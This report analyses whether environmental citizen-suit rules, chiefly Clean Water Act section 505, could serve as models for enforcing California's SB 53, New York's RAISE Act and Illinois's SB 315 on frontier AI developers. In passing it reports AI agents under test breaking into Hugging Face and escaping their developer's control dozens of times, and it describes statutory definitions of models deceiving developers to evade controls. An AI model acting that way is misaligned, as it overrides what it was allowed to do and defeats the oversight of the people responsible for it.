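# Environmental Citizen-Suit Rules as Models for Frontier AI Laws

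## How environmental citizen suits work and how frontier AI laws are enforced now

A citizen suit is a lawsuit in which a private party enforces a public statute against a violator, without seeking damages for itself. Most major US environmental statutes allow citizen suits. If a factory puts more of a chemical into a river than its permit allows, a fishing club can sue it, even though a government agency wrote the permit and has its own staff to enforce it. California and New York have passed safety laws for the companies that build the most powerful AI models, usually called frontier models. Both states leave enforcement of the safety duties to the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer.

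People disagree about whether private parties should also be able to enforce frontier AI laws. Environmental law is a natural template because Congress and the courts have spent more than fifty years deciding when private parties may sue and when they must leave enforcement to the government. But it is uncertain how well the environmental rules would fit an AI safety statute. No court has applied them to one, so any prediction has to rely on the statutes' text and on analogy.

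### A suit without damages

If a chemical plant's discharge kills oyster beds, the oyster farmer can sue for damages, meaning money to make up for the lost harvest, and keep whatever the court awards. A citizen plaintiff instead asks for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and often for a civil penalty, which the violator pays entirely to the government. In *Middlesex County Sewerage Authority v. National Sea Clammers Association* (1981), an association of people who harvested fish and shellfish sought damages under the Clean Water Act for harm from sewage, and the Supreme Court ruled that the act gave them no such claim.

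A private right of action is any power a statute gives private parties to sue under it, whether for damages or for enforcement. A citizen-suit provision creates one kind of private right of action. People debating AI bills can easily miss this distinction, because a legislature that writes "no private right of action" into a bill bars suits both by injured people who want compensation under that bill and by watchdog groups that only want the company to comply.

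The modern citizen suit began with Joseph Sax, a University of Michigan law professor who drafted the Michigan Environmental Protection Act of 1970. The act let any person ask a state court to protect air, water and other natural resources from pollution or destruction, without having to show that a permit had been violated. The judge could decide what counted as pollution, and could find an agency's standard deficient and order a better one. Congress adopted a much narrower version the same year in section 304 of the Clean Air Act, which lets private plaintiffs enforce limits the government has already set but doesn't let judges set new ones.

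Section 505 of the Clean Water Act followed in 1972 and added civil penalties, which private plaintiffs under the Clean Air Act could not seek until 1990. Congress then put versions of the provision into the Endangered Species Act (1973), the Safe Drinking Water Act (1974) and the main hazardous-waste statute (1976), among others. A later version, in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (1986), is unusually close in subject to the AI laws. It lets citizens sue companies that fail to file required reports about hazardous chemicals, even if nothing has spilled.

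The Clean Water Act's citizen-suit provision is the one worth studying in detail. The legal scholar Karl Coplan, in *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators*, calls it "not first, but foremost." In a passage reprinted in the legal reference chapter *Citizen Suits*, the Senate committee that worked on the act's 1985 amendments wrote that these suits "both spur and supplement government enforcement actions" and had deterred violators.

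### Section 505, subsection by subsection

Section 505, titled *Citizen suits* in the U.S. Code, has eight subsections. Subsection (a) lets "any citizen" bring a civil action against any person, including a company, a city or the federal government, alleged "to be in violation" of an effluent standard or limitation, or of a government order about one. (Effluent is the wastewater that comes out of a pipe.) Citizens can sue states only as far as the Eleventh Amendment allows, and that amendment shields states from most private suits in federal court. A citizen may also sue the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but only for failing to perform a duty the act makes mandatory, such as issuing a rule by a fixed date. Federal district courts hear both kinds of case, regardless of the amount of money at stake. In a suit against a polluter, the court can enforce the limit,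 usually by injunction, and impose the act's civil penalties.

The scope of this provision depends on the phrase "effluent standard or limitation," which subsection (f) defines with a list of eight items. One of them is a permit or any condition of a permit, which covers much more than numerical caps. If a permit requires the holder to take weekly samples and report the results, a citizen can sue over missing samples.

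Under subsection (g), a "citizen" is anyone, of any nationality, with an interest that the violation harms or might harm. The definition reflects the requirement of standing, under which a plaintiff must show a real injury, caused by the defendant, that the court can remedy. Federal courts derive that requirement from the Constitution, so Congress cannot waive it. Someone who stopped swimming below a factory's outfall because of its discharge can usually show standing, but someone who lives a thousand miles away and is merely angry about the river cannot. An environmental group normally gets into court by naming members who are in the swimmer's position. It is much less obvious who is injured when an AI developer departs from its own safety plan, so standing is one of the main constitutional worries about a federal citizen suit over such a departure.

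Five rules keep the power narrow:

- Before suing a polluter, the plaintiff must give notice of the alleged violation to the EPA, the state and the violator, and then wait sixty days (the notice period).
- The plaintiff cannot sue at all if the EPA or the state has already started a court case over the same violation and is pursuing it diligently (the diligent-prosecution bar), although a citizen may join such a case if it is in federal court.
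- Because the defendant must be alleged "to be in violation," in the present tense, the Supreme Court has held that the section does not cover a wholly past violation, one that ended before the suit was filed and is not likely to recur.
- Civil penalties go to the US Treasury, a rule that courts apply even though section 505 itself names no recipient.
- The court may order one side to pay the litigation costs of a "prevailing or substantially prevailing party," including reasonable fees for lawyers and expert witnesses, which is a form of fee shifting.

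Subsection (c) lets the government monitor and join a case it did not bring. The plaintiff must send the complaint to the US Attorney General and the EPA, and the EPA may intervene as of right. If the parties want the judge to enter their settlement as a court order, the judge must wait until 45 days after both offices have received a copy. The delay presumably keeps a private plaintiff from settling a public claim on bad terms before anyone in government has read them. Subsection (e) preserves other legal rights, so the oyster farmer can still bring an ordinary state-law claim. Subsection (h) lets a state's governor sue the EPA, with no waiting period, when the agency's failure to enforce the act in a neighboring state is harming the governor's own state.

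### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

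The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

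California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the capability thresholds that trigger concern, the safeguards that apply once a model crosses them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 does not prescribe what the approach should be. The document gets its legal force from the adherence duty, which requires the developer to comply with its own published framework. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

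Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller developers' reports contain mostly basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

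All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury, so stealing a model's weights would not by itself meet the definition if nobody was hurt.

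SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making them about their compliance with the framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

Under the enforcement clause, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. The penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General." A frontier developer below the revenue threshold breaks the law if it hides an incident, but the clause does not apply to it. The clause also does not authorize suits for an injunction, which is the main thing a citizen plaintiff wants from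 a Clean Water Act suit.

Strictly, the word "only" applies to the penalty. SB 53 does not expressly deny a private right of action, and it preserves rights and remedies under existing law. But California courts generally decline to infer a right to sue that the legislature did not clearly intend. A plaintiff who has lost money or property might instead sue under the state's unfair-competition law, which covers "unlawful" business practices, and argue that a breach of SB 53 is one. Whether a court would accept that argument is an open question.

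The law already allows one kind of private suit. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. They can get an injunction, and the court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. This is a private right of action but not a citizen suit, because it protects the employee's job and cannot be used to make the developer follow its framework. The provision does show that the California Legislature was willing to use private suits and fee shifting in part of the statute.

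### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments met her objections by bringing the act into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

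The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements match SB 53's almost word for word, but its deadline for reporting incidents differs. A developer has 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so delaying the formal determination does not extend the deadline.

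New York also has a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will receive the reports and can write rules and require further disclosures. The office can itself impose penalties of $1,000 a day on a large developer that fails to file a basic statement of ownership and contacts. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties for breaches of the safety duties, but the attorney general does not automatically see the incident reports, because the office only has to "consider" passing them on.

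New York's act is more explicit than California's about private suits. It provides that nothing in it creates a private right of action. To allow citizen suits, New York legislators would have to repeal or qualify that provision and write a new power to sue.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, and they face the same $1 million and $3 million penalties as in New York. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers amended the bill to make clear that private citizens cannot sue under it. From 2028, large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied with their framework and disclosure duties. The law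 firm Wilson Sonsini calls this audit requirement a first for a US state AI law.

### The first state lawsuit

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, after AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The last allegation resembles a breach of the adherence duty, but the laws cited in the caption are the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. Both allow a court to order a company to change its conduct, which SB 53's penalty clause does not. That may be partly why the attorney general used them.

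The complaint also suggests that the facts are hard to get. OpenAI told the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the office alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and a few dozen redacted communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A private group would start with less, because it has no subpoena power until it files a case.

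### Permits and frameworks, monitoring reports and incident reports

A citizen suit needs a rule specific enough to show what counts as a violation, and some evidence that the defendant broke it. Under the Clean Water Act, both come from documents. Nobody may discharge pollutants from a pipe without a permit, and permit holders must measure their own wastewater and send the results to the government in discharge monitoring reports. SB 53 has counterparts to both the permit and the reports.

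| | Clean Water Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | Discharge permit | Frontier AI framework |
| Who writes it | The EPA or a state agency | The developer |
| Usual content | Numerical limits on named pollutants, with sampling and reporting conditions | The developer's description of its thresholds, assessments and safeguards |
| How it changes | The agency modifies or renews it, generally after public comment | The developer revises it, then publishes the new text and a justification |
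| The company's own reports | Discharge monitoring reports | Transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk |
| When they are due | On a fixed schedule, often monthly | At each release; 15 days after discovery of an incident; every three months |
| Public access | Open | Transparency reports open, with redactions; the other two exempt from public-records requests |
| Who can enforce | The EPA, the state, affected citizens | The attorney general |

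The public-access row may matter most for private enforcement. Suppose a permit caps zinc at one milligram per liter and the plant's report for March gives 1.4. The company has documented its own violation in a signed public report. Many Clean Water Act suits start this way, when someone at an environmental group compares the reported figures with the permit limits. Coplan lists ease of proof and the permit system's monitoring and reporting rules among the factors that favor citizen suits under the act. Defendants also have trouble disputing their own figures. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), a federal appeals court refused to let an oil refinery escape liability by arguing that its own sampling had been faulty. The act also bars companies from withholding discharge data as a trade secret.

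Under SB 53, the equivalent records are not public. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employees' reports from the state's public-records law, reasoning that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is serious, because a description of how a model got around its controls might help someone do it again, a risk with no real parallel in zinc readings. Starting in 2027, the public will instead get an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information. So even if SB 53 allowed citizen suits, a plaintiff who suspected that a developer had reported an incident on day 40 instead of day 15 would normally know neither when the developer discovered the incident nor when it reported it, and might not know that the incident had happened.

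The framework and the transparency reports are public, though, and outsiders have already tried to build a case from them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards against misbehavior by a model with that rating before its release, and said the company did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous," and that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy and relied on proxy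 measures. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

So the public documents were enough to support a specific accusation, which is more than skeptics of private enforcement might expect, but not enough to settle it. A judge would have had to decide what OpenAI meant by a sentence it had written, and then weigh the company's internal expert judgment about what its model could do, which is much harder than reading a number off a monitoring report.

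Illinois may narrow that gap. The Illinois General Assembly requires each annual audit report to describe and explain any material deviation from the framework and disclosure duties, and requires the developer to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. From 2028, there should be a public record, written by someone other than the developer, of whether the developer followed its own framework. This is the closest equivalent in any of the three laws to a discharge monitoring report, though it will be published yearly, while polluters often report monthly.

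## The positions on letting private parties enforce frontier AI laws

An audit report describing a broken commitment is of limited use to a watchdog group that has no right to sue over it. No legislature appears to have seriously considered giving watchdogs that right. People have argued at length about private lawsuits over pollution, and to some extent about private lawsuits over AI, but hardly at all about citizen suits to enforce a frontier AI law. No one seems to have published a defense of either copying the environmental rules for AI or adapting them. The case for each position has to come from arguments about environmental suits, plus some analysis of how far those arguments apply to AI.

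### What the bills said about private suits

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes an early version under which the attorney general could ask a court to issue an injunction or even order a model deleted, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also sue for damages on behalf of "persons aggrieved." The drafters expected some victims to sue for themselves, since they directed a new state office to propose jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capabilities. The committee's summary lists no way for an uninjured watchdog group to enforce the safety duties.

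Supporters who wanted stronger oversight asked for audits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, told the committee that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework." It proposed audits by the new state office or certified third parties. Later amendments, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, would have required third-party audits from 2028.

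SB 53 followed the same pattern. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the bill already let only the attorney general sue for penalties when the penalty amount was still blank. In September the committee listed thirteen ways legislators had since narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, including dropping the audits, cutting the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and making assessments of internal-use risk confidential. The list does not mention private enforcement, presumably because there was none to remove. That may be why opponents of SB 53 published so little argument on the subject.

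*NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, was not intended to create a private right of action. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general. Legislators removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower protections. MultiState expects AI safety advocates to push for audits again but does not predict a similar push for private suits.

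The policy analyst Dean Ball drafted a model federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), that would make the biggest developers publish safety frameworks. It gives enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and includes no citizen suit. The trade publication CFO Dive described a Senate proposal that would allow suits against AI companies and override state laws on managing catastrophic AI risks, while leaving the common law in place. If Congress passed something like it, a citizen suit added to SB 53 or the RAISE Act might have no state duties left to enforce, but an injured person could still sue for negligence.

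So none of these drafts appears to have contained a citizen-suit provision. A failed amendment or a letter to a committee may have proposed one, but if so, it drew little discussion.

### Leaving enforcement to the attorney general

California, New York and Illinois have all adopted this position for their safety duties, so its supporters have rarely had to defend it. The closest thing to a published defense is from the Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a center-left think tank that opposes private rights of action in state AI laws generally. It calls such suits "vigilante actions" and objects that "private, for-profit lawyers", rather than government prosecutors, would bring them. It adds that fraudulent, unfair or deceptive uses of AI are already illegal and that state officers have the tools to deal with them. The objection about profit applies more to damages suits than to citizen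 suits, in which the penalty goes to the government, although the plaintiff's lawyers may still recover their fees.

Opponents of environmental citizen suits have made the accountability argument more fully. Phillis (2026), in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, describes the Pacific Legal Foundation's defense of Springfield, Tennessee, a town of about 19,000 people, against a Clean Water Act suit over sewage. The plaintiff, Tennessee Riverkeeper, had filed thirty other suits under the act since 2010. The foundation sees that record as part of the problem, because unelected activists had repeatedly made others spend money defending themselves. One of its lawyers, Sean Radomski, said enforcement belongs with the government because "the government remains accountable to the people."

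Radomski was discussing federal pollution law, but the point also applies to frontier AI laws. Voters elect the attorneys general of California and New York, so they can replace one who harasses developers over trivia or ignores a serious breach, a power they do not have over the director of a watchdog group.

An attorney general can also decide which violations matter. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have written some of this judgment into the law. It set a maximum penalty of $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, and gave the developer 30 days to fix the first one without penalty. Repeated knowing violations that created a material risk of death or catastrophe could have cost up to $10 million each. The final law replaced these tiers with a single maximum and has no grace period, but an attorney general can get much the same result by calling the company before suing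 it. A private group with a small budget might sue over a late document because lateness is easy to prove. It might also not know that a lawsuit would draw attention to a security weakness the company had not yet fixed.

Citizen suits could also make it harder to get a new statute interpreted consistently. In a letter reprinted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators." Citizen suits would let private plaintiffs press their own interpretations in court as well. A private plaintiff could bring a weak case early, lose it on appeal, and leave the attorney general with a bad precedent.

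This concern is more serious in New York, because the amended RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. A private plaintiff there could ask a judge to adopt a reading of the act that the department had rejected. California gave no agency comparable power, so its courts will have to settle most questions about what SB 53 means, and they can do that only if someone sues. When a law has only one possible plaintiff, that can easily take years. Nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, the attorney general's suit against OpenAI relies on older statutes.

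### Whether lawsuits would make frameworks vaguer

One objection to private enforcement is that a frontier developer can reduce its legal exposure by rewriting its own framework. This objection has no close parallel in environmental law, because a paper mill can't rewrite its discharge permit.

Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test a model's safeguards for two weeks before release. If the developer cuts the testing to one week because a competitor is about to launch, anyone who learns of it can see that the promise was broken. If the framework had promised only "appropriate external testing," the developer would probably have been safe. The more people who can sue, the riskier a precise promise becomes, and the harder the company's lawyers will push for a vague one. Private enforcement could therefore make developers comply better with their frameworks but promise less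 in them.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But California's legislators knew that a framework could be too unclear to enforce. Their July 2025 draft would have required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, required an auditor to report any passage too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. By September, legislators had removed both provisions, and the bill required a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. The enacted law therefore does less to prevent vague frameworks than the draft would have.

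How large the effect would be depends on what a private plaintiff could win. Very roughly, the expected legal cost of a specific promise is

chance of breaking it × chance that someone sues × cost of the suit to the developer.

Citizen suits would raise the second term, perhaps by a lot. If a penalty were the only consequence, the third term would stay small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large," and the leading developers earn far more. Few companies would strip the substance from a safety document to avoid such a fine. They would have much more reason to fear an injunction that delayed a major release, a court order to hand over internal emails, or a public finding that they broke their safety promises.

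Frameworks can also be vague when private parties cannot sue. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous, though only the attorney general could have sued. The argument still seems right that citizen suits would encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks. A legislature that wanted citizen suits could weaken that incentive by requiring a minimum level of detail, or by letting private parties enforce only duties that the statute itself fixes, such as publication deadlines and a 15-day reporting deadline, which developers cannot change by rewording their frameworks.

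### Copying the environmental rules as they stand

No one appears to have published a proposal to put a provision like section 505 of the Clean Water Act into a frontier AI law, so the case for one has to begin with the case for environmental suits. In Phillis's article, Richard Lazarus, a Harvard professor of environmental law, gave two reasons for allowing those suits. Congress knew that the government had limited resources to pursue polluters and that some cases would be politically awkward, not least because the polluter is sometimes the government.

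California has this resource problem. The state's Department of Justice estimated that SB 53 would cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterward, for eight lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries, and for outside consultants. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, the department said it could not absorb the cost without new funding. The estimate included setting up the incident-reporting system, which the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services, so enforcement alone should cost less. Even so, a few state employees would be checking some of the world's richest companies on questions that the companies' own researchers find hard.

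Some outsiders are willing to help enforce the law. The Midas Project, which made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, was a listed supporter of SB 53. At present it can publish an accusation and hope the attorney general acts on it. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office has to review only the reports from developers.

Citizen suits can be politically awkward, as an environmental case against a frontier AI company shows. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued Elon Musk's xAI under the Clean Air Act for running gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the required permits. The turbines power a data center across the state line in Memphis. According to Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court*, the number of unpermitted turbines rose from 27 to 57 after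 the plaintiffs gave notice that they would sue. The US Justice Department then intervened on the company's side, arguing that cutting power to AI that supports the military would harm national security.

The case, in which the environmental law organization Earthjustice represents the NAACP, concerns air permits, not model safety. But it shows that a government may side with a developer whose products it relies on. Earthjustice reports that the administration took 21 civil environmental cases to court in 2025, less than a third of the number filed in the same period of 2024. Critics dislike citizen suits because they let someone act when officials have decided not to.

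State officials also face pressures. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Newsom that the AI sector was adding billions of dollars to the state's budget, and warned that badly designed frontier AI rules could leave California "lagging behind other states or even countries" (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A state that depends on this money might hesitate to sue the companies that supply it. But California sued OpenAI fifteen months after the letter, and the worry about favored firms is currently better supported at the federal level than in California.

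Lehane also warned in his letter against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation." CEQA requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Lehane did not mention private suits, but private plaintiffs do much of CEQA's enforcement, and critics of the law blame their suits for delaying housing and other construction. Those suits challenge government approvals, whereas a suit modeled on section 505 would challenge a company's violation of an existing duty. Opponents of AI citizen suits would probably make the comparison anyway, because both kinds of suit can delay a project.

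Letting private parties enforce frontier AI laws could keep every large developer in court continuously, even if each group sued only a few times a year. The National Environmental Law Center, which has specialized in environmental citizen suits since 1990, says it has brought more than 100, or roughly three a year. In a newsletter quoted by the Deseret News (2025), it says the suits have produced more than $200 million in court-ordered penalties and pollution reductions. Tennessee Riverkeeper has averaged about two suits a year. Environmental groups choose their targets from among thousands of permit holders, but there are only a few large frontier developers, so three or four groups suing at the same rate could be enough to keep them all in court.

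Private enforcement is normal in American law. *California Law Review*'s *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II* counts more than 350 federal private rights of action and reports that private parties file 98 percent of civil rights claims, over 90 percent of antitrust claims and a majority of environmental claims. But many of these plaintiffs seek compensation for their own injuries, so the figures are weaker evidence that suits by watchdogs are normal.

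*How Private Enforcement Exacerbates Climate Change* (Mance 2023) argues that private suits limit the United States' ability to respond to climate change, a global problem quite unlike the harms that the environmental laws of the 1970s addressed. The paper is not about AI, but opponents of AI citizen suits could borrow its argument, because catastrophic risk from a model is also a poor match for rules designed around a particular river or town.

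### The bill to repeal section 304

Environmental citizen suits also face opposition in Congress. On October 23, 2025, Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the Fair Air Enforcement Act, S. 3049, which would repeal section 304 of the Clean Air Act, the first federal citizen-suit provision. Lee said that "climate extremists are weaponizing our judicial system" against Americans and their small businesses, and that his bill would stop partisan groups from dragging citizens and industries through frivolous lawsuits. The bill-tracking site congress.wiki shows no progress on the bill since its introduction.

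The repeal of section 304 of the Clean Air Act would protect businesses from private plaintiffs, and it would also end suits against the EPA for neglecting its mandatory duties under the act. It would close off the route the NAACP used to sue xAI. The citizen-suit provision in the Clean Water Act, section 505, would survive.

Lee was speaking about air pollution, and only part of his reasoning fits frontier AI. His concern for small businesses barely applies to a law whose heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. His complaint about political groups using the courts would fit better, because the most likely plaintiffs under an AI citizen suit are organizations with strong views about how fast AI should develop. A state legislator who copied the environmental rules today would be copying rules that powerful people are trying to abolish. The bill may never get a hearing, but litigants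 are also challenging citizen suits in court, arguing that they invade the president's power to enforce federal law.

### Adopting the rules with changes

Someone could support citizen suits but think the limits that environmental laws place on them would make them nearly useless against AI developers. This position, too, seems to have no published defender, so what follows is this report's own analysis.

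The environmental rules fit pollution that goes on for months. A pipe that exceeds its limit in March will often exceed it again in April, so a plaintiff can give notice, wait sixty days and still find a violation to stop. A frontier developer might break its framework once, by releasing a model before finishing a promised test, and complete the test three weeks later. By the time the notice period ended, the developer would be complying again.

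Secrecy makes this worse, because an outsider may not learn about a violation until it is over. Some violations also cannot be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights before assessing the risks, people will copy them, and no injunction will get the copies back. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers cannot shut down open-weight models outside their control. SB 53 already makes an exception to its ordinary timetable for urgent events by requiring the most dangerous incidents to be reported within 24 hours.

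A legislature could respond by shortening the wait before suing when there is imminent danger, allowing suits over serious violations that have already ended, and letting judges examine confidential reports in private. But the environmental limits also make citizen suits tolerable to governments and defendants. A law that removed enough of them would be broader than any of the environmental statutes, and judges would have fewer relevant court decisions to guide them. They would also have to rule on difficult technical evidence very quickly. California's legislators were wary of giving emergency powers even to public officials. The early version of SB 1047 let the attorney general seek an injunction only after harm had occurred or when the threat was imminent. Legislators would probably be warier of giving a broader power to private groups.

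### Suits for damages by people who were harmed

A different private-enforcement proposal does have a clear published advocate, the Future of Life Institute (2026). Its model bill, released in July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The bill includes a private right of action, allows class actions, and lets an attorney general seek civil penalties. It bars developers from forcing victims into private arbitration or making them waive liability, and gives victims six years from discovering an injury to sue. A developer that releases model weights would stay strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from them for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

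The institute offers this as a better way to make developers pay for harm, and does not argue against citizen suits. Still, damages have several advantages over the environmental model. The money goes to people who need it. The amount grows with the harm, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Developers cannot avoid liability by writing a vaguer framework, because liability depends on what happened to the victim. Damages suits also avoid some of the opposition that citizen suits attract. Radomski, for example, told Phillis that he objects to suits in which the fines go to the Treasury, and that his objection would not affect civil rights cases in which the person wronged receives the damages.

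The drawback is that nobody can sue for damages until somebody has been harmed. A developer that skips a promised test or reports an incident a month late owes nothing if no harm results. Damages may also deter the largest disasters least. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk begins at $1 billion in property damage, which is twice the annual revenue of a company that only just qualifies as a large developer. Such a company could lose everything it owns in a $1 billion disaster, so it would have no more to lose from a $100 billion one.

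Ball's writings show how hard it is to place people on this question. His draft federal statute declares that the tort tradition, the body of law on compensating people for wrongful harm, is "better suited than static regulations" to AI, but it creates no new right to sue. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that tort law has shortcomings as a way of governing the transition to advanced AI. It proposes letting developers volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies in exchange for protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A California bill took a similar approach, with civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI products, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

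Legislators seem most comfortable with private suits when the victims are easy to identify. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general or "minors who have suffered actual harm" could enforce another California bill from 2025, on AI products and children. Existing consumer law may also lead to damages suits. Lily Li, a lawyer interviewed by IAPP, said consumers could use companies' SB 53 disclosures as evidence of unfair and deceptive practices.

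A legislature does not have to choose between the two kinds of suit, since a polluter can already face both over the same discharge.

### Where the positions part

The disagreements come down to six questions:

- How soon should a plaintiff be able to sue? The environmental rules give the government sixty days to act first, which may be too long for a dangerous release, while a damages suit has to wait for an injury.
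- Who controls enforcement? With the attorney general in sole charge, one elected official can decline to sue and end the matter. A citizen suit takes away that veto unless the government brings its own case.
- Do finished violations count? If they do not, a developer may escape by complying before anyone gets to court. If they do, private groups can sue over conduct that the developer has already corrected.
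- Where does the money go? Penalties paid to the government give plaintiffs less reason to sue for profit, but leave victims without compensation.
- Who pays the lawyers? A watchdog group that wins no money for itself may need the developer to pay its legal costs, and the prospect of those fees may attract weak cases.
- Is private enforcement constitutional? A plaintiff claiming damages can point to an injury of their own. Someone suing because a developer broke its published framework may have difficulty doing so, and in federal law would also face the argument that only the executive branch may enforce public duties.

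## Notice and a waiting period before suing

Anyone copying the environmental notice rule into a frontier AI law has to ask whether sixty days is too long to wait and what an outsider could put in the warning letter.

### What goes in the letter

Suppose a fishing club finds that a factory has broken its discharge permit. The sixty-day waiting period starts when the club mails notice of the violation to the factory's owner, the EPA and the state, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) treats the postmark as the date of service. The club may be barred from suing if the EPA or the state sues the factory first, and it may no longer have grounds to sue if the factory fixes the problem.

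The federal regulation *Contents of notice* (40 C.F.R. 135.3) requires the letter to include enough information for the recipient to identify the specific standard, limit or order violated, the activity that violated it, who was responsible, and the location and dates of the violation. The letter must also give the sender's name, address and telephone number, and the details of any lawyer representing the sender.

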